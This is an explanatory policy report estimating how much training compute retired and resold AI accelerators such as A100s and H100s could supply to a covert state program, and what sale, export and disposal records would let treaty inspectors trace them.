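# Retired and secondhand data-center accelerators as an untracked source of training compute

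## What retired accelerators are and why an agreement would count them

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the matrix arithmetic behind modern artificial intelligence. Nvidia's V100, A100 and H100 are accelerators, as are Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). Large data centers hold thousands of them and replace them every few years, often while they still work. A retired accelerator is one that its owner has taken out of its original service, whatever its condition. Some move to less demanding work for the same owner. Others reach new owners through brokers, sit broken in storerooms, or go to recyclers.

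Several groups of researchers have drafted international agreements that would limit the training of powerful AI systems, which depend on knowing where the world's AI chips are. A state could sign such an agreement and then run a covert program, meaning AI development hidden from the agreement's inspectors. Old chips are one possible source of hardware for such a program. How much training compute could a state gather from them? And could records follow each old chip to a verified end, so that inspectors would notice if a batch went missing?

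### What the chips do and how to measure it

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks. A neural network uses a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. It does this by multiplying the input by large tables of weights. Multiplying a list of 1,000 numbers by a table of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns takes a million multiplications and nearly as many additions. Each row can be calculated separately, so a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units can work on many rows at once. Graphics processors were already built this way, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) traces the start of the deep-learning era, around 2010 to 2012, to the researchers who first trained neural networks on them.

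Training is the process that sets a network's weights. A program feeds examples through the network, measures the error in each output, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Inference is running the finished network to get answers. Training compute is the total arithmetic that a training run takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic operations on real numbers. FLOP/s is a speed, the number of these operations per second. Writers on AI policy often confuse FLOP with FLOP/s.

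A chip's data sheet gives its peak speed, which no training run sustains. Chips wait for data from memory and from one another, and servers stop for repairs. Utilization is the share of peak FLOP/s that a training run achieves, so that

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × running time in seconds.

An A100 peaks at about 312 trillion FLOP/s (312 TFLOP/s) in 16-bit arithmetic, a number format common in training, according to *Hardware Assumptions and Units*, an online reference for engineers. That gives 400 A100s a combined peak of about 1.25 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. At 50 percent utilization, they would perform about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP in thirty days. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the same chips would need roughly eighteen months to match it. The DeepSeek-V3 figure is from Scher, Abecassis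 and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They also use 50 percent utilization in a worked example with H100s and call their settings realistic but optimistic, and old chips from mixed sources may well do worse.

Because accelerators differ so much in speed, a bare count of chips says little. Analysts therefore convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100. The research organization Epoch AI, which keeps public estimates of chip shipments, explains in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database that it chose the H100 because it was the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The H100's 16-bit peak is about 989 TFLOP/s, so an A100 counts for 312 ÷ 989, or about 0.315 H100e,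 and

400 A100s × 0.315 = 126 H100e.

Epoch AI compares chips by their 8-bit speed instead and gets the same ratio. In the data behind its *Estimating the costs of AI chip production*, 226,324 A100s shipped in the second quarter of 2022 are equivalent to 71,362 H100e.

Converting old chips to H100e can overstate their training capacity. An H100 can also train in an 8-bit floating-point format at nearly 2,000 TFLOP/s, which the A100 does not support. 400 A100s working in 16-bit arithmetic match only about 63 H100s training in 8-bit. The conversion can also understate old chips when memory matters, since the larger version of the A100 has 80 gigabytes, as much as an H100. In November 2026 Epoch AI published a separate index for inference that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. H100e remains a good first measure of a stock of hardware, but it reflects theoretical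 peak performance.

### Why agreements track chips

A developer needs data, algorithms and compute to train a model. Anyone can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost, and a finished model fits on a few disks. Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why regulators can control hardware more easily. Large-scale training is detectable because it often takes thousands of chips in a power-hungry data center. Chips are physical objects, so a supplier can refuse to hand them over. Computing power is easy to measure and report. Finally, very few firms make the chips. Epoch AI estimates that five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) account for the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) reports that fewer than twenty plants fabricate the most advanced accelerators.

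Scher and Thiergart advise inspectors against relying on searches for data centers instead of chips. The world has tens of thousands of data centers, few of which hold AI chips, and better methods of distributed training may let several small sites work as one. Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 chips would be easy to find, and one with 10,000 probably easy. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect real difficulty below 100. The 400 A100s (126 H100e) fall near the hard end of that range. When counting chips, inspectors can start from a declared number, visit the site, check a random sample against the declaration and leave cameras behind.

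*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that a cheating state could not secretly use ordinary computers in place of accelerators, because it would have to enlist something like 5 to 10 percent of all the computers in the world. The post concedes that a large expansion of consumer hardware could change this.

The proposals often use two kinds of compute threshold, a level above which an agreement's rules apply. One limits how much compute a developer may use for training, and the other limits how much computing capacity anyone may own without supervision. Drafters set the capacity limit low enough that a forbidden training run on undeclared chips would take impractically long. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, that limit is 16 H100e, which 51 A100s would exceed.

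A chip registry records the owner and location of each covered chip and is updated at every transfer until the end of the chip's life is certified. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes one version, in which each chip has a unique identifier and producers, sellers and resellers report transfers. Some proposals also include reports on use. Under *Keep the Future Human* (2023), for example, the custodians of AI hardware would report the amount of computation to their national agency and to an international one. Such reporting works only for chips with a known custodian, and a retired chip may not have one.

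An inspector can count a retired A100 like any other chip, since it is still a physical object with a known peak speed. But retirement weakens the case for chip tracking, because the narrow supply chain helps regulators control chips at the factory, and the A100 left the factory years ago. Scher and Thiergart note that millions of AI-relevant chips already exist and that, to their knowledge, nobody has ever tracked them centrally.

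Whether that gap is worth closing depends on how one measures it. Epoch AI leaves retirements out of its totals because, by its reasoning, chip shipments grow so fast that old chips hardly affect the sum. That is reasonable for estimating the world's computing power. An inspector needs a different measure because, as Scher and colleagues argue in defending their plan to locate existing chips, the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, however small their share. Even a small share can be many chips. Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project for joint American and Chinese regulation, calls for tracking 98.5 percent of chips, according to the news summary *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive has said that the company shipped four million chips of the H100's generation outside China by October 2025, a figure that Epoch AI uses to check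 its own model. If 1.5 percent of those alone escaped tracking, 60,000 chips would be untracked.

Better algorithms also make old chips more useful. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that pace, an A100 could do next year roughly what takes an H100 this year. Their draft agreement restricts research partly to stop this decline, and if the restriction held, old chips would be no more useful than they are now.

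### Four things "retired" can mean

"Retired" can describe hardware in very different states, so an inspector who sees the word in a company's accounts learns little about whether the chip still works.

The owner may simply have moved the chip to lighter work. A cloud company that buys new accelerators for training can keep the old ones for inference or for customers with small jobs. The 400 A100s are then still in the building, and the owner could return all 126 H100e to training.

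A second group of accelerators is sold in working order. In October 2026 the American equipment dealer Core 4 Solutions offered 300 racks of used servers on eBay for $59.7 million. The racks held 9,600 A100s, according to TechRadar's *eBay lists a $60 million AI supercomputer with 9,600 Nvidia A100 GPUs*. That is about 3,000 H100e. The seller said that the racks came from a large cloud operation and that the computing racks still worked, according to the Vietnamese news site Soha's *Cụm máy tính AI gần 1.550 tỷ đồng được rao bán*. The A100 had first shipped in June 2020, more than six years before the offer, and Epoch AI takes three to six years as a typical lifespan. The seller closed the listing on 28 October because the goods were no longer available, but Mint found no confirmation of a sale, according to its article *IT hardware reseller lists GPUs from decommissioned Nvidia supercomputer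 on eBay*. The listing does not show who holds the machines now.

Some failed chips could also be repaired. The fault may be in a power component or connector while the processor still works, and one failed board can supply parts for another. The compute recovered depends on the repair rate. Suppose all 400 A100s were retired as faulty and a workshop repaired a quarter of them. Those 100 chips would provide about 32 H100e, twice the capacity limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues, from equipment the owner had written off.

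Scrapped chips are those the owner has sent for recycling or destruction. Their capacity is zero once someone has actually destroyed them. Until then, they may belong in any of the other groups.

An accounting system that relied on these labels would depend on owners to report the condition of their chips honestly, because an inspector cannot tell by looking whether a chip works. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem in their draft agreement by counting broken, surplus and decommissioned chips as functional until the agreement's technical body has certified their destruction. The draft also bars anyone from salvaging parts without that body's permission. This rule will overstate real capacity, since some of those chips will never work again, but an inspector would prefer overcounting to undercounting.

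### Two sources for a covert program

A state that wanted old accelerators for a covert program could buy them from others or keep those that its own data centers retire. An A100 might come from either source, but inspectors would have to look for different evidence for each.

Purchases draw on the whole secondhand market, including brokers, refurbishers, marketplaces and private deals. This supply could matter most to a state with few chips of its own. Purchases also leave records with outsiders. If a front company bought the 400 A100s as fifty eight-chip servers from several dealers, each dealer would have an invoice and a record of payment, and perhaps a shipping record. Most dealers would have no part in the scheme and no reason to hide these records from their own government.

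A cheating state can divert chips retired within its own borders without having to find a seller or smuggle them in. For example, a data center could report 400 accelerators as scrapped and send them to a hidden site. This supply is limited to the state's own stock, so it matters most in countries that already run large AI data centers, especially the United States and China. There is also much less evidence of this kind of diversion, because a single government may have authority over the data center, the recycler and the official who signs the destruction papers. Scher and colleagues describe a more general version of this problem as a significant challenge for their own draft, since a country could deliberately undermine the domestic effort to gather its chips into monitored sites. They expect the United States and China each to suspect the other of hiding chips. Scher and Thiergart assume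 a state willing to spend billions of dollars to defeat verification. For such a state, the price of used hardware would be a minor obstacle.

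## How many accelerators leave data centers, and when

Whether a state buys old accelerators or diverts its own, their owner has to retire them first. Owners have kept their chips in use longer than many investors expected. Most of the older hardware that could supply a covert program before 2030 is still running in its original data centers.

### Why owners retire working chips

Accelerators usually become unprofitable before they fail. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) examined the older Nvidia chips that large cloud companies have withdrawn from rental and concluded that none were withdrawn because of failures. It estimates the cash cost of running an A100 at about $0.40 an hour, of which $0.05 is electricity and the rest is colocation (space in a data center with power and cooling). Customers in 2026 pay between $1.02 and $1.58 an hour to rent an A100. At the lower price, with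 the chips rented out 70 percent of the time, the owner of 400 A100s would give up about $1.5 million a year by switching them off.

That calculation leaves out what else the owner could do with the space and power. A data center has a fixed electricity supply, and newer chips do more work with it. At the rated power in Epoch AI's data, one megawatt can power 2,500 A100s (about 790 H100e) or 833 B200s, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation (about 2,100 H100e). An owner who is short of power and can get new chips therefore has a reason to remove A100s that still make money.

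Rents can cancel this advantage, leaving an owner little to gain from replacing A100s with H100s. A megawatt powers about 2,500 A100s, which bring in $2,550 to $3,950 an hour at rents of $1.02 to $1.58 each. It powers about 1,430 H100s, which bring in $3,360 to $3,930 an hour at the 2026 prices that Zeoli reports ($2.35 on a one-year contract in March, $2.75 on the spot market in September).

Support also runs out. Once a warranty ends, the owner pays for repairs. In August 2025, Nvidia dropped the V100's generation from the new version of CUDA, the software that lets programs use its chips. A V100 still works with older versions, but its owner has to maintain them separately.

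Accounting also affects when companies retire servers, because a company that scraps a server before it is fully depreciated must record the remaining book value as an expense. Amazon took a charge of about $920 million in one quarter in late 2024, when it decided to retire some servers and networking equipment early, according to the filing that Behind the Balance Sheet quotes.

### Accounting life and working life

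A server's accounting life is the number of years over which its owner spreads the purchase cost, while its working life is how long it stays in service. *GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean, 2026) gives the example of a company that buys $1 billion of servers. The company records an expense of $200 million a year if it assumes a five-year life and about $167 million if it assumes six. The longer assumption raises profit in the early years but doesn't change how long the servers stay in service.

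Sean also compares the server lifespans given in the latest annual reports of five large owners. The smallest, CoreWeave, specializes in renting out AI chips.

| Company | Server life | Most recent change |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Six years, or five for some servers | Raised from five to six in 2024; returned some to five in 2025 |
| Microsoft | Two to six years | None stated |
| Alphabet | Generally six years | None stated |
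| Meta | Five to 5.5 years | Moved most servers to 5.5 years in 2025 |
| CoreWeave | Six years | Raised from five to six in 2023 |

Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft extended the useful lives they assume for hardware from three or four years to six in the first half of the 2020s, according to theCUBE Research. The analyst firm expects Nvidia's faster release cycle to push the figure back toward five.

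On 1 January 2025, Amazon shortened the useful life it assumes for servers, while Meta extended its estimate. Amazon attributed its cut to the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI, and the change added $1.4 billion to its depreciation for the year. Meta's extension reduced its depreciation by $2.92 billion. Two companies with this much experience disagreed about the direction of the change, so neither estimate can be a close forecast of when their chips will leave.

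The filings are also of limited use to an inspector because they report servers and networking equipment together and never list accelerators separately. According to Mint's *Big Tech accounting creates a blind spot in the AI boom*, a new American accounting standard will make most companies show depreciation as its own category from 2028. That will help investors, but an inspector still won't be able to tell from a dollar total how many A100s remain in service.

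### The dispute over six-year lives

In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle of assuming too long a useful life for their computing equipment. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. *The Useful Life Question* reports that he expected this to inflate Oracle's 2028 earnings by 26.9 percent and Meta's by 20.8 percent.

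Nvidia said that old chips are put to new work and sold to new buyers. In Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, Mihir Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton University, argues that there are too few buyers of used chips for the volume Nvidia now sells, and that each new generation lowers what buyers will pay for the previous one. Buyers also need power, cooling and expertise, so the likely buyers are largely the same companies as the likely sellers. His main evidence is rental prices. By December 2025, H100 rents had fallen from over $8 an hour to around $2.10, and A100s rented for $1.35. Kshirsagar reads these prices as running costs plus a small margin. By Zeoli's estimate, however, an A100 rented at $1.35 still earned more than three times its running costs.

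Fortune (2026) reports a related argument from the investment manager Chris Brightman. He counts an asset as obsolete once its revenue no longer covers its purchase cost, operating expense and cost of capital, and by that test he finds that AI hardware lasts much less than five or six years. The test suits an investor deciding whether to buy. Once the chip is bought, it makes sense for its owner to keep running it as long as rent exceeds running cost and nothing better could use the space. Chips could therefore stay in data centers even if Brightman is right about the investment.

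Those who defend the longer lifespan estimates point out that older chips are still useful. *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025) cites the research firm Alpine Macro, which argued that better software had made the A100 two to three times faster than it was at launch. The firm also expected demand for inference to absorb older chips, because a company can often make up for slower chips by using more of them. Google was still running seven- and eight-year-old TPUs at full utilization. Zeoli traces the opposing claim, that heavily used chips last one to three years, to a single 2024 post that quoted an unnamed architect at Alphabet.

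The price of a one-year H100 contract then rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said customers renewing multiyear rentals of Hopper chips, the H100's generation, had agreed to pay up to twice the original rate. Kress has an interest in saying so, but Zeoli's rental figures are consistent with her claim. Kshirsagar had predicted that H100s would become uneconomic to run once Blackwell chips were plentiful. Nvidia had shipped about three million Blackwell chips by October 2025, but a year later the older Hopper chips cost more to rent.

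A three-year working life is therefore no longer a plausible assumption for the A100 or the H100. It is unclear whether six years is right for the much larger purchases of 2025 and 2026, because the high rents come from a shortage. The investor Tomasz Tunguz told Observer that nobody knows how long they will last. Zeoli also shows that a chip can lose value quickly while it stays useful, since an H100 bought for $40,000 in 2023 would earn about $101,000 after running costs over six years, half of it in the first two.

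### What has left so far

The best public evidence of how long chips stay in use comes from cloud companies' announcements that they will stop renting out a type of chip. Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure stopped renting out Nvidia's K80 about seven years after its launch. Azure withdrew the V100 in September 2025, after eight years, and Google Cloud shut down its last P100s on 21 September 2026, after nine. Zeoli, who collected these dates, counts from each chip model's launch, so the chips themselves were often younger. A V100 that Azure installed in 2020, for example, was about five years old when the service closed. The dates also don't show where the chips went, since the owner may have kept them for its own use.

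The A100 has not yet reached this point at CoreWeave. In August 2026 the company signed a contract for A100s that runs to 2029, when the oldest chips of that type will be nine years old. During the 2026 shortage, contracts like this kept chips in data centers by letting owners who might have sold six-year-old hardware rent it out for several more years.

The evidence does not suggest that AI accelerators are already being resold in large numbers. Shipments have grown so quickly that most chips are too new to be retired. Zeoli calculates that if the installed stock grows by 50 percent a year, 61 percent of it is at most two years old. Epoch AI believes many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are still in service. Even the 9,600 A100s in the Core 4 Solutions listing are only about 1 percent of those shipped since the start of 2022.

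Company disclosures reveal little about how many accelerators leave data centers, or when. Amazon says that reusing and reselling data-center hardware since 2020 has prevented 225,000 metric tons of carbon dioxide emissions, but this figure covers all kinds of equipment and does not separate what Amazon sold from what it kept. Amazon's early server retirements in 2024 are just as hard to interpret because the company did not say which servers it retired.

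Chips that cloud companies design for themselves have even less of a resale market. Google and Amazon put their TPUs and Trainium chips in their own data centers, and Epoch AI (2026) attributes all of these chips to the two companies in its ownership data. There appears to be no public offer of used TPUs or Trainium chips comparable to the A100 listing. This could change, because Google has begun selling TPU systems to other companies. Observer reports that those sales contributed to Google Cloud's growth in the third quarter of 2026. A TPU sold in 2026 will be six years old in 2032. Before then, a covert program would be more likely to get old TPUs by diverting them from Google or its recyclers than by buying them from a dealer.

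### Estimating the retired pool

Shipment records allow a rough forecast of when older chips will leave. The method treats the chips shipped in one year as a cohort and assumes that a certain share of each cohort retires at each age:

chips retired in a year = sum over past years of (chips shipped in that year × share retired at their present age)

resale pool = chips retired × share released in working order.

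Epoch AI's shipment estimates begin in 2022, about a year and a half after the first A100s. The figures below for 2020 and 2021 are therefore assumptions, with about half as many A100s shipped in 2021 as in 2022, and 100,000 in the second half of 2020. The table includes the A800 and H800, which Nvidia made for China to comply with American export rules. They have the same H100e ratings as the A100 and H100. Epoch AI combines the H100 with the H200, a version with more memory.

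| Year shipped | A100 and A800 | H100, H200 and H800 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 100,000 (assumed) | none |
| 2021 | 350,000 (assumed) | none |
| 2022 | 731,000 | 39,000 |
| 2023 | 286,000 | 1,006,000 |
| 2024 | none counted | 2,672,000 |
| 2025, to October | none counted | 707,000 |

Epoch AI's figures are uncertain. Its 90 percent interval for A100s in the second quarter of 2022 runs from 173,000 to 294,000. The Hopper total is more certain because Epoch AI's estimate of 4.3 million outside China is close to Nvidia's figure.

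In the middle case, a quarter of each cohort retires at age six, half at seven and a quarter at eight. The high case shifts these retirements one year earlier, for an average age of six, which is the accounting life in most of the filings. The low case shifts them one year later, for an average age of eight, which is when Azure withdrew the V100. The share of retired chips that owners release in working order is a guess, set at 25 percent in the low case, 50 percent in the middle case and 75 percent in the high case. Few retired chips are likely to be faulty, so a low share would mainly be due to owners keeping, dismantling or shredding working ones.

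In the middle case, for example, half of the 2022 cohort of H100s and a quarter of the 2023 cohort retire in 2029, for a total of about 271,000 chips. Half of these, about 135,000, reach the resale pool.

V100s need a separate estimate because Epoch AI does not count them and most shipped before 2020. One machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory held 27,756. The middle case assumes that 200,000 were still in service worldwide at the start of 2026 and that they retire at an even rate over three years. The low and high cases assume 100,000 and 300,000. A V100 has a 16-bit peak of about 125 TFLOP/s, so it counts as 0.126 H100e.

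The next table gives the working chips released each year, in thousands. Because of rounding, some rows do not add up exactly.

| Chip | Case | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | Low | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| V100 | Middle | 33 | 33 | 33 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| V100 | High | 75 | 75 | 75 | 0 | 0 | 225 |
| A100 | Low | 0 | 6 | 34 | 96 | 131 | 267 |
| A100 | Middle | 13 | 69 | 191 | 262 | 163 | 698 |
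| A100 | High | 103 | 287 | 393 | 244 | 54 | 1,081 |
| H100 | Low | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 68 | 70 |
| H100 | Middle | 0 | 0 | 5 | 135 | 590 | 730 |
| H100 | High | 0 | 7 | 203 | 885 | 1,323 | 2,419 |

Converted to thousands of H100e, the three types together come to:

| Case | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 3 | 12 | 33 | 109 | 157 |
| Middle | 8 | 26 | 69 | 218 | 642 | 963 |
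| High | 42 | 107 | 336 | 962 | 1,340 | 2,788 |

In every case the supply is small in 2026 and far larger by 2030. The assumed number of V100s hardly matters, since doubling it would add only 13,000 H100e to the middle case over five years. The assumed number of early A100s matters more at first, because they are the only A100s that retire in 2026 and 2027 in the middle case.

The 9,600 A100s in the Core 4 listing would be about three quarters of the middle case's A100 supply for 2026. One dealer is unlikely to hold that much of the world's supply, so some owners are probably retiring A100s sooner than the middle case assumes. The high case's supply for the year is about ten times as large as the listing.

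When most H100s leave service depends heavily on how long owners keep them, because Nvidia shipped so many in 2024. If H100s retire at an average age of seven, about 1.5 million will leave service by the end of 2030. That number rises to 3.2 million at an average age of six, and to 4.2 million, or nearly all of them, at five, the shorter of Amazon's two accounting lives. Owners might retire chips that early if the shortage ended and rents fell back toward running costs.

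A few companies could cause a surge in the supply of used accelerators. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own over 70 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. If two or three of them retired their H100s in the same year, a forecast based on average retirement age would miss the surge.

The totals also leave out newer chips. Epoch AI's data show that about 2.3 million Blackwell chips shipped between January and October 2025, each equal to about 2.5 H100e. Under the high case's retirement ages, a quarter of them would leave service in 2030 and add about 1.1 million working H100e, nearly doubling that year's supply. In the middle and low cases, these chips would add nothing before 2031.

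The middle case's five-year total is less than half the TPU capacity that Broadcom, Google's manufacturing partner, shipped in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts that quarter's shipments at two million H100e. The five-year total is still about 60,000 times the 16 H100e limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

A state that diverts its own retired chips does not depend on owners offering them for sale. Epoch AI counts about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s shipped before the United States banned their export to China in October 2023 or in the final weeks of sales that year. At the middle case's retirement ages, about 98,000 of the A800s and 87,000 of the H800s would leave service by the end of 2030. These retired chips would total about 118,000 H100e, without subtracting broken chips or counting smuggled ones.

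## How retired accelerators reach new owners, and what records remain

A retired accelerator usually passes through several companies before someone uses it again. Each company keeps records for its own purposes, such as collecting payment or protecting customers' data. An inspector could often trace the chip by combining these records, but no company or government agency holds all of them.

### From the rack to the next owner

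Suppose a cloud company sells fifty servers, each with eight A100s, for a total of 400. Its staff remove the servers from their racks and hand them to an IT asset disposition (ITAD) firm, which wipes, resells or recycles used computing equipment for clients. The ITAD firm may sell to a new user or to a broker, who can arrange a sale without handling the hardware. A refurbisher may then repair the servers or split them into parts. The table shows the usual records, though practice varies and many sales skip steps.

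| Step | Who holds the server | Usual record | Who can normally see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Original owner | Asset list with the server's serial number | Owner, auditors, lenders |
| Data wiping | Owner or ITAD firm | Certificate listing the wiped drives | Owner and ITAD firm |
| Testing | ITAD firm or refurbisher | Test report, sometimes with each accelerator's serial number | Tester and likely buyers |
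| Sale | ITAD firm or dealer | Invoice, payment, delivery note | Both parties, their banks and carriers, tax authorities on request |
| Refurbishment or splitting | Refurbisher | Parts inventory and new invoices | Refurbisher, and each buyer for its own purchase |
| Export | Exporter, then carrier | Customs declaration with product code and value, any export license | Customs and licensing agencies |
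| New use | New owner | Asset list, warranty transfer if any warranty remains | New owner, sometimes the manufacturer |

Each server has a serial number, and so does each accelerator inside it. Nvidia's diagnostic software can read the number stored in an A100, but a company that tracks its equipment by server may never record it. Its asset list would then show that 50 servers left without identifying any of the 400 accelerators inside them. If someone had swapped the accelerators beforehand, the list would look the same. Printed labels can also wear off. NDTV Profit's *Is Nvidia RTX 5090 Scalping Bubble Bursting?* mentions the owner of a consumer graphics card whose warranty claim reportedly failed in September 2026 because the serial number had faded.

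Data wiping often produces careful paperwork because the owner wants proof that no customer's files left with the hardware. The wiping certificate lists the server's drives, which hold those files, but it may omit the accelerators because their memory loses its contents when the power goes off.

Lenders keep their own records of chips that secure a loan. CoreWeave arranged to borrow $2.3 billion against its H100s in 2023, according to *GPU Resale vs Rental* (2026) by Barkr, a firm that values equipment for lenders. Such a lender needs to know which chips it could seize, and the borrower would normally need the lender's consent to sell them.

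Nvidia knows its first customers and sometimes visits them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) mentions a $120 million order large enough that Nvidia's staff had to inspect the installation. Nvidia may see a chip again if it fails under warranty, which normally lasts three years, according to *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (Reuters, via BNN Bloomberg, 2025). By the time most A100s and H100s retire, their owners have little reason to contact Nvidia.

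Records become harder to follow when someone splits a machine into parts. Barkr says that servers with eight accelerators sell about four times faster than single cards, because the buyer of a single card must supply a compatible computer. That gives dealers a reason to keep servers whole. Very large old machines are harder to sell intact because, as ServeTheHome noted, few sites have over a megawatt of power to spare for an old supercomputer. The American government auctioned Cheyenne, a retired supercomputer with 8,064 ordinary processors, for $480,085 (Tom's Hardware, *Multi-million dollar Cheyenne supercomputer auction ends with $480,085 bid*). ServeTheHome estimated that the processors and memory alone would fetch close to $700,000 on eBay. If the buyer dismantled Cheyenne and sold the parts, thousands of smaller sale records would follow the original one.

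The Cheyenne auction left a public record of the machine's price and faults, information that private dealers have no reason to publish about their own sales. About 1 percent of Cheyenne's nodes had failed over seven years, mostly because of memory errors, according to the listing quoted in PC Gamer's *There's still time to bid on this decommissioned petaflop supercomputer*.

Exports create government records, but customs codes are too broad to identify accelerators. In the international product codes, heading 8471 covers computers and 8473 covers their parts. Neither distinguishes used equipment from new, or a server full of A100s from an ordinary server. American exporters also report value, destination and any export-control classification. They do not have to list chip serial numbers, and the government keeps the filings confidential.

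Comparing import records with a physical count can still reveal a large gap. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, while Nvidia had counted Megaspeed equipment equivalent to about 86,000. Epoch AI, which quotes these figures, treats the 50,000 missing chips as possible smuggling but accepts that possibly none of them reached China. Most of these chips were new. A similar comparison for used chips would need import records that identify accelerators, and those rarely exist.

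### The 300 racks on eBay

In October 2026, Core 4 Solutions offered 9,600 A100s in the largest public listing of used accelerators on record, but outsiders learned little from it. Each of the 300 racks contained four computing servers, with eight A100s each, and three management servers. The A100s were the 40-gigabyte version, which has half the memory of the larger one.

The dealer asked for $59.7 million or the best offer. The asking price works out to $199,000 a rack, or about $6,200 for each A100 and its share of the other equipment. Tom's Hardware's *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay* put the main components at $28.1 million, made up of roughly $24 million for the accelerators, $3 million for the processors and $1.1 million for the memory. TechRadar repeated the estimate and said the asking price was considerably higher. Tom's Hardware thought the price reasonable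 because its estimate left out the racks, cooling, power supplies and networking. Clubic's *NVIDIA : un supercalculateur géant avec 9 600 GPU A100* reports eight fast network cards in each computing server, or 9,600 in all, which a buyer would need to train one model across many servers.

The listing did not name the cloud company that had used the racks. The Russian technology site iXBT noted that nobody outside the deal knew where the machine had stood or how long it had run (*Почти 10 000 ускорителей Nvidia, 4200 процессоров AMD, и всего 60 млн*, 2026). The Minnesota dealer accepted no returns, so a buyer would have had to test the hardware or trust the dealer's statement that it worked.

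Eleven people were watching the eBay listing and one had added the racks to a shopping cart, neither of which is a commitment to buy. The page offered free standard delivery to an American address and overnight delivery for $50. Those terms are implausible for 300 racks, so any buyer would have had to arrange transport privately. Core 4 later closed the listing, with no confirmed sale. It may have sold the racks outside eBay, or their owner may have decided not to sell. Another dealer could also have bought them to resell in smaller lots.

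An investigator with legal powers could probably settle the question quickly. If Core 4 bought the racks, it has an invoice naming the previous owner, and if it sold them, it has one naming the next. An international inspector would need the American government to obtain those documents or require the dealer to hand them over.

### Marketplaces and prices

Some companies now specialize in matching buyers and sellers of used accelerators. Compute Exchange, a marketplace that began by selling reserved time on AI chips, opened a service for used and refurbished hardware on 17 July 2026. Buyers submit requests, and the company finds suppliers and helps with logistics, according to SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026). Compute Exchange says requests have ranged from hundreds to tens of thousands of chips, mainly A100s and H100s, but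 has not said how many led to sales. In the middle case, owners release about 13,000 A100s in 2026, which would not cover a single order for 20,000, so some requests may be impossible to fill with used hardware.

A marketplace like this could help an inspector, because one company would know the buyer, the seller and the results of any tests. Compute Exchange (2026) announced that buyers can have chips checked with SiliconMark, which it describes as independent verification. But SiliconMark comes from Silicon Data, whose founder also runs Compute Exchange, so the test is less independent than that description suggests.

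Prices for the same chip vary widely, and few of the published figures come from completed sales. IntuitionLabs (2026), a weak source that compiles sellers' prices, could not obtain eBay's completed-sale data. It listed refurbished 40-gigabyte A100s at around $7,800 and cited a Reddit user who reported prices of $2,000 to $4,000. In July 2025, Thubron reported higher prices in China in *China sees surge in Nvidia AI chip repair businesses despite export bans*.

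| Chip | Price each | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|
| A100, 40 GB | About $2,500 | Tom's Hardware's rough estimate, October 2026 |
| A100, 40 GB | About $6,200 | Core 4's asking price, including the rest of the racks, October 2026 |
| A100 | $10,000 to $15,000 | Barkr's own figure, April 2026 |
| A100 | $20,000 to $30,000 | Chinese black-market price from Thubron, July 2025 |
| H100 | $15,000 to $28,000 | Compute Exchange's own unverified estimate, from IntuitionLabs, 2026 |
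| H100 | $25,000 to $30,000 | Barkr's own figure, April 2026 |
| H100 | $45,000 to $53,000 | Chinese black-market price from Thubron, July 2025 |

At Barkr's prices, Core 4's accelerators would have been worth $96 million to $144 million, well above what the dealer asked for the complete racks. The smaller memory may explain part of the difference, and Barkr says that uninstalled hardware is worth less than hardware in a working data center with secure power. Barkr also has an incentive to report high values, since it sells valuations to lenders who want reassurance that chips hold their value.

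At the prices in the table, 400 A100s would cost between $1 million and $12 million, which a state program could easily afford. Inspectors might not be able to detect a large secret purchase from a rise in resale prices, because ordinary price movements could easily hide it. For example, Barkr's index of resale prices rose 7.65 percent in March 2026, which Barkr linked to Blackwell chips entering the resale market and a shortage of H100s.

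### Sudden surpluses

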